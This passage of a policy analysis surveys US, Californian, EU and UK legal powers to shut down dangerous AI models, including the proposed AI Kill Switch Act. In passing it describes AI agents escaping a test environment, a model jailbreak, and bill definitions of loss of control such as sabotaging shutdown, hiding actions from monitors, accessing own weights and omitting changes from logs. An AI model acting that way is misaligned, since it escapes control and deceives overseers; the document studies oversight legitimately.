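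The Department of Energy has used the section to keep power available. In May 2025 it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open days before its planned retirement, then renewed the order every 90 days. Michigan and environmental groups challenged this in the federal appeals court in Washington, arguing that there was no real emergency. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers, which reduced demand on the grid while the computers kept running. In a real shortage, an order to deliver power elsewhere might leave a data center without any, but using the section to cut off a customer while power is plentiful would be the opposite of its purpose.

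Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, allows a much wider range of orders but in narrower circumstances. The president must first declare a grid security emergency in writing. Such an emergency can be a physical attack, a geomagnetic storm, an electromagnetic pulse or "a malicious act using electronic communication" that disrupts, or is about to disrupt, equipment essential to the grid. The Secretary of Energy can then order whatever emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability. The orders last up to 15 days and can be renewed. They can bind any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure, probably including a large data center.

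Section 215A would be the best statute available for stopping an AI agent that was attacking the grid from a known data center. A judge would be unlikely to block an emergency order during an attack just because software arguably can't act maliciously. The section would be useless against an agent that was stealing money or copying itself without affecting the grid. The procedure is also untested, since no president declared a grid security emergency in the law's first ten years.

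### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the usual basis for American sanctions. Unlike the DPA, it lets the president forbid activity outright. Once he declares a national emergency, he can block or prohibit transactions in property, or its use, if a foreign country or national has "any interest" in it. An order can take effect as soon as he signs it. IEEPA does not expire, but each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Andrew Boyle of the Brennan Center for Justice, whom Bullock and colleagues quote, found in 2021 that IEEPA had been the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976.

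The threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. Foreign hackers who had stolen a model, or a foreign army using one, would meet this requirement. On a fair reading, a training run that went wrong in California would not meet it, even if foreign investors had paid for part of the data center.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs. The majority held that the word "regulate" in the statute doesn't include a power to tax. The ruling matters less for a shutdown, because the statute also contains the words "block" and "prohibit". But it does show that a majority of the Court will read an emergency law closely even when a president invokes national security. Three of the justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to use clear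 wording when it delegates a power of great economic or political importance. Mehra had argued a year earlier that this doctrine might apply to the use of the DPA on AI. An order stopping the country's most valuable companies from developing their main product would be an obvious candidate for it.

IEEPA's exemptions for personal communications and "informational materials" are a narrower obstacle. In 2020 the first Trump administration used IEEPA to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A federal judge in Washington blocked the ban on downloads hours before it was due to start, and a judge in Pennsylvania later blocked the rest, both relying largely on these exemptions. A chatbot also delivers information to its users, so its developer could argue that the exemptions apply. Bullock and colleagues thought it unclear, however, whether they cover model weights.

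### Closing communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) is the law people usually mean when they talk about an internet kill switch. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, the president may use subsection (c) to shut down radio stations and any device that emits radio waves in a certain range and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress had enemy bombers in mind, but the wording could arguably cover many modern computers. Bullock and colleagues doubt that a court would accept that reading, and they note that servers connected by optical fiber may not fit the definition.

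No president has ever applied the subsection to computers, but in December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Franklin Roosevelt relied on section 606 to give a federal board power to take over or close private radio stations.

Subsection (d), which the memorandum doesn't discuss, fits a data center better. It lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication", and cables carry nearly all of a data center's traffic. But he must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. If a hostile country were running the attack, he could use this power to cut network connections quickly, without going to court first. The power would not apply to an accident at an American company. Disconnecting a site also wouldn't stop a training run happening entirely inside the building.

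### Going to court

The Justice Department could also ask a federal judge to order a shutdown. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if the government shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once. A longer injunction requires a hearing, where the government must show that it is likely to win, that it faces irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor a shutdown.

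The Justice Department has stopped software with a court order before. In April 2011 it obtained a restraining order against Coreflood, a network of computers that criminals had infected to steal banking passwords. Officials replaced the criminals' control servers with one of their own, which sent infected machines a command to stop running the program. An escaped AI agent that was breaking into computers would be a similar case if someone had located the machines it was running on.

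The department still needs a legal claim, and training a very capable model is not illegal in the way that hacking and fraud are. If a dangerous training run had not yet harmed anyone, government lawyers would probably have to argue that it was a public nuisance, and they would need technical evidence that a judge could assess overnight. A company that wanted to publish its model weights could also raise the First Amendment. In the 1990s, courts struck down rules against publishing encryption software as prior restraints on speech, though Bullock and colleagues think the argument is weaker for weights, which no human can read.

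The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, has already reached settlements that required several firms to delete models built on illegally collected data. Those settlements ended long investigations into consumer privacy, and Bullock and colleagues saw little sign that the agency wanted a wider role in AI safety.

### The president acting alone

If no statute applied, a president might claim that the Constitution itself grants the power to order a shutdown. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were hours from a national strike. President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that the army couldn't fight without steel. The companies complied under protest and sued. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, 6 to 3, because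 neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion supplied the test that courts still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act and weakest when Congress has opposed it. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome depends on events. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had rejected a proposal in 1947 to allow the seizure of plants in labor disputes.

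An AI shutdown would probably fall for now in the "twilight zone," where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president the power to act. That could change if Congress voted down one of the pending proposals for a shutdown power, because a later president would then, like Truman, be claiming a power that Congress had refused to grant. A president would have the strongest claim to act alone when repelling an attack already under way, such as one by an AI system that had penetrated military networks, and the weakest when halting a training run as a precaution.

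In the 1952 steel case, the government described the DPA's procedures for requisitioning property as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress let the requisition power expire the following year, so a president today has fewer statutory powers to take over a private plant than Truman had.

### Three orders, seven powers

The table shows how each power applies to the three test orders, assuming the emergency is inside the United States and the official reads the law in good faith.

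| Power | Who acts, and on what finding | Halt a training run | Disconnect a data center | Withdraw a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | President or a department; national defense | Possible if the government needs the chips | No clear basis | Only by taking over the chips it runs on |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy secretary; electricity emergency | No | Only by redirecting power in a real shortage | No |
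| Federal Power Act, section 215A | President, then energy secretary; grid security emergency | Only by cutting the site's power | Yes, to protect the grid | Only by cutting power to every site that runs it |
| IEEPA | President; largely foreign threat | Only with a foreign interest | Only with a foreign interest | Only with a foreign interest, and open to the TikTok objection |
| Communications Act, section 706 | President; war or threat of war for cables | No | Network only | Only by closing networks |
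| Court injunction | Federal judge; likely violation of law and irreparable harm | Possible, but hard before any harm | Possible | Possible |
| Inherent powers | President; no statutory finding | Very weak | Best case is an attack under way | Weak |

None of these powers clearly lets an official halt a domestic training run on the grounds that the model might be dangerous, though training is the activity that raises the most concern about loss of control. The powers are stronger the more closely an emergency resembles something Congress anticipated, such as a foreign enemy, an attack on the grid or a crime.

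### Would companies obey, and would judges defer?

The exact wording of the law might matter little in a real emergency, because the president could issue an order under whatever law came closest, the company would probably obey, and judges might hesitate to overrule him. Anthropic obeyed an order in June that rested on a doubtful reading of export law. The steel companies gave up their mills and then sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 55 days after Truman's order. If an emergency lasted only a week, an order could serve its purpose even if courts struck it down two months later. Mehra, who is skeptical of broad executive power, notes that the Supreme Court was especially deferential on national security when it upheld President Trump's entry restrictions in 2018.

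The best evidence against relying on a general emergency statute is the effort to ban TikTok. The 2020 ban, improvised under such a statute, never took effect. Congress passed a law aimed specifically at the app in 2024 over the same national-security worry, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025, a week after hearing the case. But the 2020 ban gave TikTok weeks to go to court before it took effect, and an emergency order would not.

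Courts may not be the main source of delay. On June 12, according to a source close to Anthropic, the company missed a deadline that officials had set by phone and acted only after the formal letter arrived. If that account is right, even a company prepared to obey wanted a legal basis first.

A utility or cloud provider would have reason to hesitate before cutting off a customer, because doing so could breach a contract worth billions of dollars. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages when they comply with an order under it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists that protection among the few provisions that never expire. A president acting on his inherent powers could not offer the same protection, so the company's lawyers would have to decide whether following his order was worth the risk.

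Existing law is probably enough to take a public model offline for a few weeks if its developer is inclined to cooperate. It is much less reliable if the developer believes its training run is safe and worth fighting for, or if the shutdown depends on a third party. A halt meant to last for months, or to cover every developer at once, would give companies time and reason to sue. One developer could then win the right to resume training while its competitors stayed shut down, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* in June 2025 that judges generally can't block a federal policy for anyone who is not part of the lawsuit.

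## American proposals for a dedicated shutdown power

Congress could close most of these gaps with a dedicated law. Since July 2026, its members have made at least five proposals that would let federal officials stop or block a dangerous model, and California has published plans for its own power to do so. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on July 23.

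### The AI Kill Switch Act

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connects the bill's timing to the OpenAI agents' escape that month. Lieu argued that the country needs the law to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and civilian agencies defend their networks.

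The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) fall on large commercial developers. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates a "covered technology" or a system that incorporates one, offers that technology to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. Personal, academic and non-commercial operators are exempt.

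The secretary would have to revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account what the models can do and how developers make the weights available. Without revisions, larger and larger training runs would fall below the dollar threshold as computing gets cheaper.

Also within 90 days, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end user access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. In writing the rule, the secretary would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company could first slow the model down, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, or move its users to a backup system or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether such steps could disrupt critical infrastructure.

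The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which can be any of four things:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology;
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
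- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

If the secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that such an incident "has occurred", the secretary may order the company to take proportionate action. The company must then preserve the weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. CISA must check compliance itself, for example through an audit or an on-site inspection, a step that the June order against Anthropic did not include.

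A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but its petition doesn't suspend the order. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't prevent that court from suspending the order while it considers the case, so a company with a good argument might get relief fairly quickly.

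Fines run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and a chance for a hearing. Even the larger fine might not deter the biggest developers. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, and it might accept a few weeks of fines to stay ahead of a rival. The Attorney General could also ask a district court to enforce the order, which is probably a more serious threat because executives who defy a judge risk being held in contempt.

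One exception could undo much of this. A company does not violate the law if it corrects a "technical defect" within 30 days of discovering it. That is sensible for minor lapses, but as written it might also excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed when officials needed it.

### What an order could reach

Based on the public facts, the secretary could not have issued the June order under this bill. The jailbreak of Fable had killed nobody, and the model had done what a user asked without hiding anything from its monitors. Government lawyers might have argued that the model was pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, but by that reasoning every successful jailbreak would count as a loss of control.

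The bill covers the July escape less clearly than its sponsors probably intended. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents when they escaped. A judge would probably rule that the test ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company's lawyers could argue that the exclusion still applied. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system leaves its test environment would fix the problem.

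Whether the bill covers an unreleased model depends on what else the company sells. A laboratory with no products falls outside the bill, however capable its model, because it offers nothing to third parties. OpenAI and Anthropic would be covered entities because of their public services, and an unreleased model that cost enough to develop would seem to be a covered technology. An order could then stop the company from deploying that model internally. The company could reply that the definition of a covered entity refers throughout to "such technology", meaning the particular system it sells, and a court might agree.

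The text applies less clearly to training runs. None of the four required abilities mentions training, and a half-trained model may not yet be a system "developed" with the necessary computing power. But an order "may include" the four listed actions, which implies that it may include others. After an incident with a released model, the secretary could therefore argue that a proportionate response includes halting work on its successor. Without an incident, the secretary would have no basis for an order.

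The same gap exists for dangers that officials can foresee. The sponsors' press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires that something has already gone wrong. Suppose government testers found that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The secretary couldn't order the developer to withdraw it until someone had used it and ten people had died. The restriction is much milder for loss of control, because concealment and unauthorized access to weights count as incidents in themselves and may happen long before any damage.

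For these early-warning incidents, the threshold may instead be too low, because the bill sets no minimum severity for concealment or loss of control. A coding assistant that changes a configuration file it was told to leave alone, then omits the change from its log, arguably meets both definitions. The only limit on ordering a shutdown in that case would be the requirement of proportionality.

The secretary might also hear about an incident far too late, because companies would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. California's current AI safety law, SB 53, also allows 15 days for most incidents, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Congress could copy that provision almost word for word.

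Of the seven parts of a shutdown lever, the bill is strongest on authority and verification. It has no provisions for restart, so an order would have no expiry date and the secretary would not have to set conditions for lifting it. Companies would have to maintain the ability to shut down but would not have to rehearse it, and CISA's shutdown standards would be voluntary and due three months after the binding rule. Orders could go only to the covered company, so a cloud provider, utility or network operator would have no duty to step in if the developer had lost control. The bill also lacks the protection from lawsuits that the Defense Production Act gives to companies that comply.

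### Other proposals in Congress

Later proposals would also create a regulator to find out which models are dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three such bills. In each, a new body in the Commerce Department would oversee tests of advanced models, and the government could block models it judged too dangerous.

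Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. His version relied on independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and it set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the bill, has since published a stronger revision that allows stricter state laws. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. Her version is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and has no binding federal safety standards.

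Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to the Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a government license before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Licensing would let the government act before an incident, but it would help less with a model that its developer never meant to release.

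The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into AI companies' internal operations. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model's release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other input goes into developing them. It could require a set level of human oversight too, which would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research.

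The draft would also give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to halt a model. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the test as "a serious and immediate danger". A danger can exist before anyone has been hurt, so this test is forward-looking, unlike the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. The halting power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. During that time, the secretary could stop a model, but the evaluators whose evidence ought to justify the decision might not yet be in place. The government was in roughly that position in June, when it had an order ready to sign and relied on Amazon for the facts.

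Some senators have been working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress chose this approach, California's plans might never take effect.

### California's second attempt

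California came close to requiring shutdown mechanisms in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the finished model and any modified versions under the developer's control. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed the same ability for their customers' work.

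SB 1047 covered training runs and cloud providers better than the AI Kill Switch Act, but it gave officials less authority. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, although the attorney general could have sued over violations and sought an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models based on their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, relies on published safety plans and incident reports. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 also lists whistleblower protections and civil penalties.

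The events of 2026 revived the idea of requiring a way to shut down advanced AI. In September, Newsom issued an executive order that convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He asked them, among other things, how companies and the state could make sure someone could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm. The advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI and legal systems at Johns Hopkins University, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who once advised the federal government's AI safety institute. California's Government Operations Agency consulted them and the state's Office of Emergency Services, and published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18.

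The California governor's announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a report that recommends the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

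Under the shutdown proposal, each company would write a layered "Risk Containment Protocol" for shutting down its models, someone would have to verify the protocol, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Combining verification with emergency orders makes sense. Under the House bill, the government would have to order a shutdown before it could discover that a company's mechanism doesn't work, whereas verification should reveal this beforehand. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers, makes a similar point, calling an order that nobody can execute "a paper control".

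The layers matter because any one of them may fail. A developer can stop its own service with little damage to anyone else, but it may refuse or may have lost control. The California report, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, also includes a role for internet and power companies, which could still act in that situation, though doing so would cut off other customers.

An order would take effect before any court reviewed it. The federal law on surface coal mining has a similar rule. An inspector who finds an imminent danger to the public must order the mine to stop at once, without a hearing. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), partly because mine owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. They could also ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security the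 same period but, unlike the mining law, would count silence as an answer.

A state may have a stronger legal basis than Congress for creating such a power. The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, while states have a general authority to protect public safety. In March 2020, Governor Gavin Newsom used California's emergency law to order residents to stay at home, which closed much of the state's economy overnight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so state officials could serve an order directly on their executives.

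California would have less power over infrastructure. Many of the data centers that run these companies' models are in other states, and a Texas utility has no duty to obey a California official. California could order a company to shut down a model running in Texas, but if the company refused or couldn't comply, the state would need Texan or federal help. The company would also argue that one state was regulating the whole country's use of AI. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling weakened that argument by letting California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, most of which live on farms in other states. But a worldwide shutdown would go well beyond a ban on sales inside California.

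### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

| Proposal | Who could order or block | Main power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Shut down or restrict a model after an incident | Introduced July 23; not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in Commerce | Block a dangerous model | Revised version published; not enacted |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Refuse to license a release | Introduced December 3 |
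| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Emergency halt; block a release | Discussion draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Federal government | Block unsafe models; override state laws | Draft reported in September |
| SB 1047 (California) | No official; attorney general could sue | Company must be able to stop models and training | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (California) | State government | Immediate shutdown in an emergency | Recommendation; needs legislation |

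Congress has also not enacted Senate bill S. 5417 or a House bill by Representative Kean on the same subject. All the federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In California, Newsom is about to leave office. According to the Bureau of AI, the governor-elect has said that starting in January he will work with the legislature on the recommendations.

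The SAFE AI Act is probably the best starting point for the next Congress, since it has a sponsor from each party and covers models before release. But one Republican is little support for a bill that would put government staff inside the country's most valuable companies.

### Who decides, and on what evidence?

Much of the criticism concerns the triggers. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who makes the decision, what gets shut down, and when a shutdown is justified. The Bureau of AI adds that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are standards that require judgment, and that neither specifies what evidence would meet it. An official would have to work out what they mean during the emergency.

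Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a precise trigger can come too late. The AI Kill Switch Act has the most exact trigger of any proposal, ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but officials could invoke it only after the disaster. Congress wrote a better test in the mining law, which defines an imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone can correct it. The mine owners in *Hodel* complained that such criteria were too vague, but the Supreme Court disagreed. A similar test would let officials stop a model that was about to help someone make a weapon.

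The comparison is limited because inspectors had seen many unsafe mines before 1981, while nobody has seen an AI system cause a catastrophe. Competent people can disagree about the same evidence, as they did over Fable. A law could reduce this problem by combining a general standard with a published list of warning signs, such as a model acting outside its test environment or hiding its actions from monitors. Officials would have to investigate these signs immediately, but the signs alone would not authorize a shutdown.

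If several proposals passed, it would be even less clear who decides. The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Commerce and an official in California could each have power over the same model. One might order it shut down while another was relying on it to defend hospitals or power stations against an attack. Federal orders would normally prevail over state ones, but that would not help a company that received two conflicting federal orders.

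### Could the switch itself cause a disaster?

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that fears borrowed from science fiction make bad policy. The practical worry is that an enemy could trigger the shutdown mechanism for a widely used model, or forge an order to do so, which might disable thousands of businesses at once.

Mandated access has gone wrong before. American law requires telephone companies to build their networks so that the authorities can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into several of those companies and reportedly reached the wiretap systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the secretary only 90 days to issue the rule on shutdown mechanisms, which would leave little time to work out how companies should secure them.

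However, that bill leaves the shutdown controls with the company, and the secretary would order the company to use them. Developers can already turn off their own services, as Anthropic did in June, so a hacker with full control of a developer's systems could cause an outage today. The bill mainly adds a new kind of order that companies must obey, which someone could forge. Authentication is a fairly well understood problem, and requiring a second approval inside the company would make a forgery harder to exploit. The bill requires neither safeguard, though CISA could add them by rule.

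The *Examiner* piece opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has attacked air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. A switch that runs on those servers would be useless. The scenario is a good argument against relying on the developer's software alone and for including cloud and power companies, as California's report does, but it is a weak argument for having no plan.

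### Political abuse

The power to shut down a company's main product within hours is an obvious way to punish the company or extract favors from it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's view of the June order, which is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. Several features of the AI Kill Switch Act would worry a company that had fallen out with the White House. The secretary is a political appointee who must consult two other officials but does not need their agreement. The definition of a loss of control is broad enough to cover minor misbehavior, and an order can last indefinitely.

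The bill would still constrain the government more than export law did in June. The secretary would have to determine that a particular kind of incident had occurred, choose a proportionate response, explain it in a report to Congress, and defend it in a court named in the bill. The lack of a deadline weakens the reporting requirement, and the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from public-records requests. Congress could improve the bill considerably by making each order expire after a couple of weeks unless a judge extends it.

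Such safeguards would bind only an administration that used the new law. The bill doesn't repeal or limit the Commerce Department's export powers, so a president who found the new procedure inconvenient could issue another "is informed" letter instead. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only route to an emergency shutdown. The government would then have no emergency shutdown power in cases the statute failed to cover. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, doesn't cover models that are dangerous but haven't yet caused an incident.

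### Services that depend on the model

A shutdown also hurts people who had nothing to do with the emergency. The Bureau of AI advises companies that rely on another firm's model to work out now what would happen to their operations if an order disabled that model. It suggests that they document who can turn off each important system, how long that takes and what would break, then test the procedure in a live drill where feasible. The June shutdown gives little indication of what would break, because Fable had been public for only three days.

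The AI Kill Switch Act deals with this problem better than with most others. It allows responses short of a full shutdown, requires a warning to users where practicable, and directs the secretary to consider critical infrastructure when writing the rules. Moving customers to an earlier version is probably the most useful of these options, since developers usually have one available and it can keep most services working. It would fail if the earlier version had the same flaw, or if the emergency were a stolen password or a compromised data center that affected every version. Software built and tested around one model can also fail unexpectedly on another, so a hospital or bank would need to have tried the older version before the emergency.

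## Powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union already has a law that lets officials take a dangerous AI model off the market, while Congress is still debating a similar one. British ministers rejected a new shutdown power in 2026, although an older emergency law may already give them much of it. China has the broadest powers of the three and has used them to shut down other kinds of computing.

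### What the EU can withdraw

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. A company that offers such a model in the EU must assess and reduce its risks, secure its weights, and report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

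Article 93 lets the Commission request that a company restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawing a model means halting further supply, while recalling it also covers customers who already have it. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, equal to 30 days of the highest daily fine in the AI Kill Switch Act.

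In a normal case, a panel of independent scientists might alert the Commission to a risk, or the company might report an incident. The Commission could then demand documents and, if those weren't enough, test the model itself. It could also open a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any resulting safety commitments legally binding. The dialogue is optional, and the Act doesn't expressly require an evaluation before a withdrawal. Companies normally get at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure, but the Commission can skip this when the matter is too urgent. On paper, the Commission could request a withdrawal within a day, and the company would have to ask the EU's General Court to suspend the request.

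The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, until at least December 2027. They did not change the start date for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. There appears to be no public case yet of the Commission using Article 93 to withdraw a model.

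These powers do not cover training runs, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that happen before a model goes on the market. A developer that plans to sell in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, so officials may know about a training run they have no power to stop. The Act also mostly excludes models that a company uses only for its own internal work.

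### Why market access is a weak lever

If an agent running in a Texas data center began breaking into German hospitals' computer systems, the Commission could have the model withdrawn from the EU, and the developer would block its European customers. The agent would keep running in Texas and could continue the attack, which doesn't depend on European customers having access to the model.

The power can also leave machines running inside Europe. If a company served American customers from a data center in Ireland, it could withdraw the model from the European market without switching off the Irish servers. Ireland's government might be able to shut them down under its own law, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. And a recall couldn't delete copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

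Italy's experience shows that a market order can work quickly when the company wants to stay in the market. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. In January 2025 the same authority issued an order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, after the company said that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it.

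The European Commission's control over market access is more useful before an emergency than during one. Few developers want to give up hundreds of millions of customers, so the Commission can press them to fix a flaw, and they will often fix it for users outside Europe too. But a developer that believed it was close to a decisive lead might well accept losing the European market for a few months.

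### Britain's "last-resort powers"

The most specific British proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would tighten security rules for essential services and extend them to data centers. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let regulations give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to "direct the shutdown of" data centers, or of AI systems that they use or deploy. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament (MP) from Leeds, proposed the amendment, and eleven other MPs signed it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the proposal.

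The minister could have given an order only with reasonable grounds to believe that someone or something had compromised an important network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk". The amendment defined such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or "severe, large-scale harm to human life". Unlike the damage threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, this test would have let the minister act after the network was compromised but before a catastrophe occurred.

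Sobel also covered preparation, which the American bill mostly neglects. The regulations would have had to make data center operators install the equipment needed to obey an order, give the minister a secure communication channel, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The minister would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. The regulations could also have let officials close premises or turn off systems themselves when an operator broke the rules. In that case the operator could have asked the High Court for relief, including compensation.

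The amendment was much weaker on training runs. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, wrote that it would help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to TechRound, a startup news site. The text gives little support for this, because the AI system behind the emergency had to be already available to many people in the UK or to essential services. That excludes half-trained models and most internal deployments. The equipment rules also covered data centers used for training, so officials could have closed a site that lacked the equipment, but they would have had no such grounds if the developer had installed a working off-switch.

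Passing the amendment would not have created the power immediately either. Under its wording, regulations "may" confer the power, so a government that disliked the idea could have chosen never to write them.

### How the amendment failed

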